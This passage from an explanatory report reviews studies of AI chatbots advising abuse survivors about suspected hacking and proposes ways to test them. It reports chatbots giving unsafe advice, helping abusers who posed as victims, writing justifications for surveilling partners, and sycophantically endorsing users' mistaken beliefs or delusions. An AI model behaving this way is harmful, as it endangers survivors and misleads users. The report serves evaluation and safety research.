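The accuracy ratings are harder to trust. Both experts rated all 30 answers completely accurate, yet in the full results they found inaccuracies in at least 44% of each system's answers. A random sample of 30 would almost certainly have included some inaccurate answers, so either these 30 were unusually good or the experts later became stricter. Each expert reviewed the other's later ratings, which should have caught some mistakes.

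### What the experts found

The experts rated 268 answers to the apparent victims' questions and judged 86% of them imperfect, meaning they fell short on accuracy, completeness or safety. An answer could count as imperfect for leaving out one relevant precaution, so an imperfect answer wouldn't necessarily have harmed someone. Most answers were at least partially complete.

The safety ratings are more worrying. The experts judged 54% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, the lowest share of the four assistants, and 74% of Aimee's, the highest. GPT-4o also had the lowest share of inaccurate answers (44%), and Ruth had the highest (62%).

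These comparisons are rough because the experts rated GPT-4o on all 139 questions but the other three on only 43. With so few answers, Aimee's 74% has a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 85%. The interval for GPT-4o is about 46% to 62%, and GPT-4o was rated on a different mix of questions. GPT-4o also supplied just over half of the 268 answers, so the 86% reflects its performance more than the others'.

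Neither chatbot service specialising in abuse did better overall than the general models with their safety-centred prompts, though one of them, Ruth, gave safer answers than Claude. A chatbot designed for survivors doesn't necessarily give them safer technical advice.

### Errors that affect diagnosis

The researchers sorted the shortcomings into 45 recurring patterns. Five are directly relevant to how someone would interpret and respond to a suspected hack.

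| Error | Times found |
|---|---|
| Listing static, odd texts, pop-ups or adverts as signs of spyware | 10 |
| Failing to mention that an abuser's detailed knowledge of phone activity can be a sign | 21 |
| Recommending a VPN against spyware, account hijacking or online harassment | 21 |
| Failing to warn that changes could lead to escalation | 80 |
| Failing to advise against tipping off the abuser | 88 |

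These counts are not error rates. Many of the questions had nothing to do with spyware, so 10 false signs could be a large share of the answers in which a model listed any signs.

One of Ruth's lists included "clicking, static, or echoes" during calls. Such noises usually have ordinary causes, so a frightened person who checks her phone against the list may well conclude that someone has hacked it. The researchers, who support survivors at tech clinics, had not found these signs reliable. An abuser knowing more than they should is far better evidence of monitoring, but some answers left it out.

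GPT-4o suggested a VPN to a person whose ex kept trying to get into their accounts. A VPN hides a user's internet address from websites and can hide their browsing from someone who controls the home router, but it doesn't stop spyware from reading messages on the phone or an ex from signing in to their email with the right password. Someone who follows this advice may pay for a VPN, feel protected and stop trying to find out how the intruder is getting in.

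Other errors also resembled advice for keeping out a stranger. Nineteen times, the chatbots recommended securing the home Wi-Fi when the problem was spyware or a partner who lived in the home. In 11 cases involving shared accounts, they suggested changing the password, although the abuser might control the account.

An answer can identify the problem correctly and still be dangerous if it omits the risk of escalation. When asked what an ex who owns the family phone plan can see, GPT-4o suggested getting a separate plan. A survivor who read the answer worried that this "could lead to an argument as to WHY I want to do it".

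Tipping off the abuser can also prevent a correct diagnosis. If a woman confronts her ex about an app on her phone, he may be able to remove it before anyone examines the device. A later scan will find nothing, and she may conclude that she was wrong.

### What survivors thought of the answers

The researchers also used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse. Each read five questions with chatbot answers, then rated how confident they would feel about following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow.

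Participants were at least somewhat confident that they could follow the advice in more than 87% of their ratings for Claude and Aimee, and in 72% for Ruth. Aimee received the highest average rating for confidence and the lowest for difficulty, even though the experts had judged its answers unsafe most often.

The researchers then found no significant difference between survivors' ratings of answers that experts considered perfect and their ratings of imperfect ones. Only 22 of the answers were perfect, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The survivors were also judging whether they could follow the advice, not whether they should. "Delete the app and change every password" is easy to understand but would be dangerous for some people. A company that relied on users' ratings to improve its assistant could reward confident, convenient answers that put people at risk.

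Survivors were more critical in their written comments, raising the fear of escalation 72 times and complaining 71 times that answers were overwhelming. Of those 71 complaints, 41 concerned Ruth, which had answered one question in 692 words. The researchers had asked Ruth for as much detail as possible, which likely contributed. But they had asked Aimee for the same and it drew only seven such complaints, so other features of Ruth's answers, including a standard introduction before each one, probably mattered more.

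The experts and the survivors wanted partly incompatible things. The experts marked answers down for leaving out precautions, while many survivors already found the answers too long. In a conversation, an assistant could ask who might be responsible and then give only the precautions that apply. The study tested only single replies, so the chatbots couldn't do this.

### Newer models on general security advice

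GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are several generations old. Two 2026 studies tested newer models, though on a much wider range of security questions.

Meiklejohn and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT 5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each of the 450 questions, and another model used these schemes to grade 40,500 answers. Its grades correlated well with the experts' (0.85, where 1 is a perfect match).

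The average score was 82%. Models averaged 83% on questions about compromised accounts and devices, 82% on harassment (including stalking and partner abuse), and 88% on scams. But 14% of all answers scored below 65%. That share ranged from about 7% of GPT 5.0's answers to 36% of those from Qwen 3, a Chinese open-weight model.

Newer versions were not reliably better. Qwen's score rose by 16 percentage points between versions, but scores in the other model families changed by no more than three points, and some fell. A more recent model might do better on these questions, but a later release date is weak evidence that it does.

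The average score in Meiklejohn and colleagues' test was 82%, while experts in the abuse study called at least 54% of every system's answers unsafe. The two studies used different models and questions, and they also scored answers differently. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' test, no criterion is worth more than five points, and the marking scheme that they publish in full has a maximum of 43. On a scheme of that size, an answer that left out one five-point warning but did everything else right would score 88%, yet the experts in the abuse study could call it unsafe.

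Some low-scoring answers contained serious failures. When a user asked about removing spyware, most models gave technical instructions without mentioning that sudden removal could provoke violence. When asked about hiding a location from an abuser, one model suggested wearing a disguise to a shop because "abusers rarely go to stores midday". Another advised someone who suspected a malware infection to get rid of the device.

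Models also accepted users' mistaken beliefs. One user described an elaborate method of destroying sensitive files and was "pretty sure" that it worked, although it could leave recoverable copies. The models averaged only 53% on this question. Someone who is sure that her ex has installed spyware presents a similar difficulty, because the easiest way to sound helpful is to build on what she already believes.

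Kim and colleagues tested five models on 270 requests for security advice that users had sent to chatbots. They submitted each request ten times, scored the answers from 1 to 10, and counted 7 or more as good.

| Model | Average score | Requests with an average of at least 7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.52 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% |
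| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% |

The choice of assistant therefore makes a large difference. Llama 4 misread "dox", which means to publish someone's private details, as the antibiotic doxycycline. The top three models' scores are less certain because those models also did the scoring, and GPT 5.5 and Gemini each rated their own answers highest. The researchers averaged the three sets of scores to reduce this bias. The commercial models also had web search, which probably helped them.

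Both studies suggest that models handle scams particularly well. Gemini averaged 8.95 on social engineering (the use of deception to get money or access), the highest average for any model in any of Kim and colleagues' nine categories. This is encouraging for people whose only evidence of a hack is a pop-up or a threatening email.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether a model's ten answers to the same request agreed. GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97% of requests and Claude on 92%. In one pair of highly rated answers from Claude, one said that HTTPS, the secure connection that web browsers mark with a padlock, both encrypts the connection and verifies the website's domain, while the other said that it only encrypts the connection. A worried person who asks again for reassurance may get a contradiction and have no way to tell which answer is right. Llama 4 was the most consistent model but gave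 the worst advice, so getting the same answer twice doesn't mean it is right.

Earlier studies found some of the same problems. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which language models sometimes endorsed common misconceptions about security. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* summarises a later evaluation of answers to 900 security questions, which found outdated guidance, incorrect instructions and a tendency to recommend too many security products. The VPN advice in the abuse study fits that tendency.

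### Requests from would-be abusers

The 54 questions the researchers set aside included one asking for spyware that works on recent iPhones. All four chatbots sometimes helped with such requests. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of them, but that is probably only four answers each, because the experts appear to have rated those two services on only six of these questions.

The prompts made this test harder because, in effect, they had an abuser pose as a victim. The researchers reused their prompts from the other questions, which told GPT-4o and Claude that the user was a victim of partner abuse and told Ruth that the questions concerned only the user's own devices. They did not run the same requests without these false claims, so the study can't show how much the claims helped.

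Making an assistant more suspicious of everyone won't solve this. Kim and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders can ask for nearly the same thing, and that a model trained to refuse more attackers may also refuse more people who need protection. A woman who asks how a hidden tracking app works may want to find one on her own phone or install one on someone else's.

Dual-use apps add to the difficulty. The abuse study found that models tend to treat parental-control apps as legitimate because app stores sell them. An assistant can usually learn more from whose device the user wants to inspect, and whether that person knows, than from the app's name.

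Newer models differ widely in how often they refuse to help with digital abuse. On 21 December 2025, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch sent six AI systems 1,600 requests each for messages justifying such abuse, such as tracking a woman without her consent (*The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, 2026). Four systems, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat, refused fewer than 1% of the requests. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%.

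Even ChatGPT and Claude were more lenient when the victim was a partner. The researchers wrote 300 pairs of requests that differed only in how they described the woman, for example as "my wife" or "a stranger". ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when she was a partner, and Claude 10.8 times as often. The researchers favoured the kinds of request most likely to succeed, so these ratios may not apply to ordinary use. Claude's lapses in the main test mostly concerned monitoring, and it usually added a warning but still wrote the justification.

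A system that writes an excuse for surveillance may still refuse to explain how to carry it out. The finding is troubling even so, because partners are the people most likely to have the access that this kind of monitoring requires. If a model takes "my wife" to mean that the monitoring is a private matter between a couple, it will be most permissive in the cases where the risk is greatest.

All six systems refused nearly every request once Lyu and colleagues added a notice that it would be judged under a European Union directive on violence against women. The systems could evidently recognise the abuse when prompted to look for it. But every request in the study sought to justify abuse, so the results don't show whether the same notice would make the systems refuse to help victims.

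### Advice without a diagnosis

None of these studies established whether anyone's device or account was compromised. The experts and scoring models rated written answers, and most of the questions came from people online whose phones nobody could examine.

An assistant can therefore score well without diagnosing anything. If a woman asks whether her ex has hacked her phone, it can tell her to check her account's list of devices, run a scan and call an advocate before making changes. That is good advice whether he has installed stalkerware, knows her email password or has a friend telling him where she goes. A high score doesn't show whether the assistant could tell these cases apart, or whether it would revise its assessment when she reported what she found.

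The single-reply format hides other strengths and weaknesses. An assistant might ask the right question in its next reply, or it might start cautiously but agree with the user after she repeats her fear ten times.

These tests also left out assistants that can inspect a device, since all of them used text alone. The LiteLLM transcript is only one case, and the user was an engineer who knew enough to doubt Claude Code's first answer.

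## How can these responses be tested?

Testing an assistant's diagnoses is hard mainly because testers seldom know whether the device in a real report was hacked. Forum questions can therefore test only the quality of the assistant's advice. Clinic records help only a little, because they often don't establish whether anyone exploited a weakness. Testers who need cases with known answers have to create them.

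### Mock consultations

Havron and colleagues used role-play to train consultants. One researcher played a client and set up a realistic scenario in advance, which could include spyware or a badly configured account. Another played the consultant without knowing the scenario. Afterwards, the group revealed the scenario and discussed what to improve. The same method can also measure accuracy, because the researcher playing the client knows what is wrong with the device.

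A tester could put an AI assistant in the consultant's place. If the assistant can inspect a computer, the role-player would bring a real laptop with a hidden problem. Some laptops should have no problem, since testing only compromised devices can't reveal false alarms.

Medical schools do something similar with standardised patients, people trained to portray the same illness the same way for every student. But human role-players are slow and expensive, and comparing ten assistants on 500 cases would take 5,000 conversations. Researchers who test medical AI therefore often have a language model play the patient.

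### A simulated user

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from a medical journal into conversations. A doctor or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A "gatekeeper" model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. The researchers' best system diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly, while general doctors working without reference materials averaged 20%. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026, and Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the tool was more than twice as accurate as the doctors in that version.

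At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when the file lacked a result, which revealed which tests were irrelevant, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent results that fitted the case. A hacking test could have the same flaw. If the simulated user knows everything about her Apple Account but nothing about her Wi-Fi, the assistant can infer that the problem is in her Apple Account. Real users often don't know the answer, so the simulated user should sometimes be unsure about relevant details too.

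The simulator needs the true state of the phone, but the person it plays shouldn't know it, or she may simply announce that she has stalkerware. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026), another medical test, separates the patient from a "reporter" that supplies test results. It also splits the patient's history into single facts and allows at most two in each answer. The case of the woman whose ex knew about the garden centre could work like this:

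| Fact | Where the simulator keeps it | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| She told nobody about the trip | The user's memory | Asking who knew about it |
| Her ex bought the phone | The user's memory | Asking who has owned or handled it |
| An iPad at his house uses her Apple Account | The device record | Opening the account's device list |
| He has been using the iPad to follow her | The scoring key | Nothing in the conversation |

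### Making the user realistic

Frightened people leave things out, contradict themselves and defend their own theories. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) can make its simulated patients terse, long-winded, slow to mention an important fact or insistent on their own diagnosis. All of these traits would suit simulated users in a hacking test, especially insistence that they have been hacked. In *VeriSim* (2026), one medical model's score fell from 78.4 to 62.8 when the simulated patients communicated less clearly.

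Simulated users have faults of their own. *MirrorBench* (2026) lists wordiness, slipping out of role and losing track of what the user wants. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones on online shopping tasks. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. On tasks the assistant had completed 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39.0% of real customers in the United States. On tasks it had never completed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of them.

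The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its results differed from real ones by an average of 20.3 percentage points for them and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more encouraging. Simulators given a profile of each user's background and writing style rated assistants much as people did, with a correlation of 0.7 on maths tutoring and document writing. Neither study involved anyone in danger, so a hacking test should use several simulator models, report how much the results vary, and repeat some cases with human role-players.

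### Matched cases

An assistant could guess the answer from tone if every compromised user sounded alarmed and every safe one sounded calm. Test writers can prevent this by writing cases in pairs that start with similar or identical messages but have different hidden facts.

| Kind of case | First version | Second version | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same symptom, different cause | An ex knows her location through an old tablet | He knows it through a tracker in her bag | Whether the assistant finds the cause |
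| Partner involved | She says that she suspects her husband | She mentions him only if asked who set up the phone | Whether she gets safety warnings either way |
| Implausible belief | A man blames a satellite, and his accounts are secure | He blames a satellite, and his brother can read his email | Whether the assistant checks without adopting the theory |
| Scam message | A virus warning appears, and the user closes it | The user calls the number and gives a stranger control | Whether the assistant asks what happened next |
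| Would-be abuser | A woman wants to find a tracking app on her own phone | A man asks the same about "my phone", but it is his wife's | Whether the assistant notices whose phone it is |

In the last pair, the man should let details slip, such as having to wait until the phone's owner is asleep. If all his messages were identical to the woman's, no assistant could tell the two apart, and the test would only measure whether the safest answer to give both of them was harmless.

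The scorer should give credit for a pair only if the assistant handles both versions well. An assistant that always blames the user's ex would get many single cases right but few pairs.

A case can also have several causes. Havron and colleagues describe Carol, a composite client who found a spyware purchase on a joint credit card statement. Her ex-husband had also changed the recovery details on her email account and bought a tablet for their children. If an assistant found only the spyware, he could still get into her email, so the scorer should mark each cause separately.

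### Choosing the share of real compromises

A test needs enough real compromises to measure how often an assistant misses them. If an assistant catches 16 out of 20, its detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Catching 160 out of 200 narrows the interval to about 74% to 85%.

However, adding compromised cases makes the test less like everyday use. Suppose an assistant says "hacked" to 80% of people who have been hacked and 20% of people who haven't. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on the proportion of people in the test who have been hacked.

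| Share of real compromises | "Hacked" answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |

A company could therefore raise the figure from 8% to 80% without improving its assistant, so anyone publishing a result must report the share. Tests of diagnostic systems can have an extreme form of the same problem. Nori and colleagues' original cases included no healthy patients, so the researchers could not measure how often their system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

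Testers can reasonably write equal numbers of compromised and uncompromised cases, then weight the results to match the rate of compromise in a specific group. For spyware among survivors like the New York clinic's clients, the compromised cases would carry 7% of the total weight. Without this weighting, an assistant that correctly treated spyware as rare would appear to underestimate its likelihood.

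### Scoring probabilities

An assistant is well calibrated if events that it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The Brier score measures how close its probabilities are to the actual outcomes. It is the average of (p − o)² over all cases, where p is the stated probability of a compromise and o is 1 if the device was compromised and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. Stating 80% gives a squared error of 0.04 if the compromise is real and 0.64 if it isn't.

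An assistant can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance is p and the assistant states q, its expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², where lower is better. The slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest when q equals p.

When 20 of 100 reported hacks are real, always answering 20% gives a Brier score of 0.16. That answer is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it is the same for every user. A tester should therefore report this baseline score beside the assistant's.

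Assistants rarely give users percentages, so *BayesBench* (2026), which tests how models judge social disputes, asks for one in a copy of the conversation after each new fact. The original conversation continues without the question. A hacking test could do the same, then compare the estimate with what the assistant told the user. An assistant that puts the chance of spyware at 8% in the copy but tells the user "he's in your phone" has raised a false alarm.

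### Scoring questions

A useful question reduces uncertainty about the cause. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a medical test that measures this as information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty.

Suppose four causes are equally likely: account access, software on the phone, a tracker in the car and a talkative friend. The uncertainty is two bits, because two yes-or-no questions could identify the cause. In this simplified case, asking whether the ex knew about a train journey that she kept secret would separate the first two causes from the last two, reducing the uncertainty by one bit. Asking whether the phone is hot would barely reduce it.

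Good questions can also replace expensive or disruptive steps. Nori and colleagues describe a hospital patient who had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary AI model ordered scans and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The researchers' system asked about hand sanitiser first and diagnosed the patient correctly for $795. In a hacking test, the equivalent of the scans might be a factory reset that one question would have made unnecessary.

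Information gain shouldn't be the only measure, though. Asking "Can he see this phone?" may reveal little about the cause, but the answer could show whether it is safe to continue.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose that 20 of 100 cases are real compromises, and that a miss counts as 10 points of harm and a false alarm as 3. These point values are invented, based on the assumption that false reassurance is usually more harmful than a false alarm.

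| Assistant | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "hacked" | 0 | 80 | 20% | 80 × 3 = 240 |
| Always says "safe" | 20 | 0 | 80% | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Catches 16, with 16 false alarms | 4 | 16 | 80% | 4 × 10 + 16 × 3 = 88 |

The second and third assistants have the same accuracy, but the second never helps anyone who has been hacked, and its errors do more than twice as much harm.

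The ranking depends on the share of real cases. If only 2 of every 100 were real, always saying "safe" would receive a penalty of 20. The third assistant, with its detection and false alarm rates unchanged, would receive about 63, almost all of it from false alarms. It beats always saying "safe" only when more than about 7% of cases are real. A good assistant would raise fewer alarms among people at low risk, and the test should give it enough information about each user to do so.

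The test also needs to allow answers such as "I can't tell yet, so check your sign-in list". Suppose each check adds a penalty of 0.5, and checking everyone finds 16 of the 20 compromises with no false alarms. The 100 checks add 50 and the four misses add 40, for a total of 90. Telling everyone to check therefore does about as well as the third assistant, but no better.

### Safety warnings and ease of action

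Testers should keep dangerous failures out of the total score, or many small successes could outweigh them. For each case, experts should list the warnings that apply and mark those whose omission could lead to violence or loss of evidence. Testers can then report these omissions separately, along with any unnecessary warnings the assistant gave.

The number of things the user has to do may matter more than the length of the response. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* surveyed abuse survivors, whose comments raised technical difficulties 92 times and money 43 times. Testers could ask role-players to carry out the first recommended step on a real phone, then record whether they succeed, how long they take and whether they change anything by accident.

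### Drift towards the user's belief

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to users' delusions, using real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave models stretches of up to 20 messages, scored the next reply, then discarded it and moved on to the next point in the original conversation.

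The original chatbots showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 86.2% of the replies tested, compared with 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Part of this drop occurred because the researchers deliberately chose harmful conversations, not because chatbots improved. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, showed such behaviour in 50.3% of its new ones.

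Less sycophantic models were not always safer. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had the lowest rate of sycophancy (9.9%), but it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

Longer conversations made several problems worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

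Moore and colleagues also summarise earlier tests that used simulated conversations. Yeung and colleagues found that many models confirmed delusions, and Paech, using Spiral-Bench, found that every model tested reinforced them. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes another method, in which simulated users imitate real people's Reddit posts and talk to a chatbot for many turns.

Testers can't simply reuse these tests for reports of hacking. If a woman says her ex reads her email, agreeing with her is a mistake only if he doesn't, so the tester needs to know whether he does. Moore and colleagues also discarded each reply, so a model had no chance to calm the user or make things worse over time.

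A hacking test could have a simulated user repeat "I know he's in my phone" ten times without adding any facts. If the assistant's estimate of spyware rises from 8% to 35%, it has drifted by 27 percentage points. The user should then report that her ex quoted a note she never sent or synced, which should raise the estimate sharply. An assistant that ignores the note is poorly calibrated, even if repetition didn't move its estimate. Other simulated users should insist that nothing is wrong despite strong evidence, because an assistant can also drift towards false reassurance.

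### Graders that reward the wrong answers

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, shows how a detailed marking scheme can work. For each conversation, doctors write criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each, and a language model decides which ones a response meets. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 of these criteria to Google's AI-written search summaries. About 70% of them described something to include, and the rest described something to avoid.

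The scoring scheme should deduct points for steps that don't fit the case, particularly dangerous ones. Otherwise, an assistant can gain points by mentioning everything. It could recommend a scan, a reset, a VPN, new passwords and a call to the police, and get credit for whichever was relevant.

The points given to each item can be arbitrary. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no clear reason why one item counts for more than another. Experts also disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), 94.1% of the cases studied had exactly two graders, so most disagreements were ties. A third expert could break the tie, but the tester should still report the disagreement.

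Model graders are more reliable when the question has a definite answer, which is another advantage of using cases with known causes. In *VeriSim*, a model's agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.87 on whether a simulated patient stuck to the facts. It was 0.57 in Moore and colleagues' study, where graders judged behaviour such as endorsing a delusion.

A grader can also share the assistant's mistakes. If both treat static on a call as a sign of spyware, the grader will reward the error. Testers can guard against this by telling the grader the true cause, using graders from different companies, and including answers that experts know to be wrong.

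Testers should not count a pleasant conversation as a success. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) found in *ToolTurns* that scores for dialogue quality and task completion could rank models very differently. The best model completed 69.6% of individual requests but only 39.8% of whole conversations.

The abuse study's ratings suggested that survivors and experts may also value different things. Survivors often disagreed with each other too, perhaps because advice that is easy for someone with her own phone plan can be impossible for someone whose husband pays the bills. Averaging all the ratings into one score would hide these differences. It is better to report expert safety ratings and survivor ratings separately, and to ask survivors why a step would be hard.

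### Involving survivors

In the abuse study, survivors rated answers that the researchers had already checked, rather than discussing their own abuse with chatbots, which might have retraumatised them. To find participants without mentioning abuse, the researchers asked 1,133 people about bad experiences with technology and invited the 141 who described abuse by a partner. An ethics board approved the study, and the main survey paid $3.50, or about $14 an hour.

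Leaving survivors out of the design also has a drawback. The researchers acknowledge that neither survivors nor practitioners had validated their criteria. Testers could pay survivors to review assistants' answers to invented cases and say which would have put them at risk. Testers should first ask survivors whether it is safe to take part on the device they would use, and let them stop at any time without losing payment.

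Tests that use real conversations also need to protect the people in them. Moore and colleagues removed names with software, then had eight team members check the excerpts by hand. They did not release the longer conversations because they couldn't reliably anonymise them. In a hacking test, even changing names may not be enough, since an abuser could recognise a date, journey or threat. Researchers need support as well, and those in the abuse study met regularly to talk about the effects of reading distressing material.

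### Following real users

Success with simulated users would not show that an assistant helps real ones. A cautious first study could test the assistant at several tech clinics. With consent, it would read each client's written description of the problem and record an assessment that neither the client nor the consultant could see. The consultant would then examine the devices and accounts as usual, so a wrong assessment couldn't harm anyone.

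The clinics would have to examine everyone in the study, including people the assistant considered safe, to find any hacks it missed. They would also need a category for cases they couldn't settle and a follow-up some months later in case new evidence appeared.

Such a study would have to be large. If 7% of clients had spyware, finding 50 cases would take about 700 clients, compared with 44 in the New York field study. If 2% of people had a compromised account, finding 50 cases would take about 2,500 people.

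Users should see the assistant's answers only after earlier tests have produced good results. Researchers would then need to record what happened to them, including any lost data, wasted money, false accusations and changes in an abuser's behaviour. Participants would need a safe way to report back and an advocate they could reach quickly. The researchers should decide in advance how much harm would stop the study.
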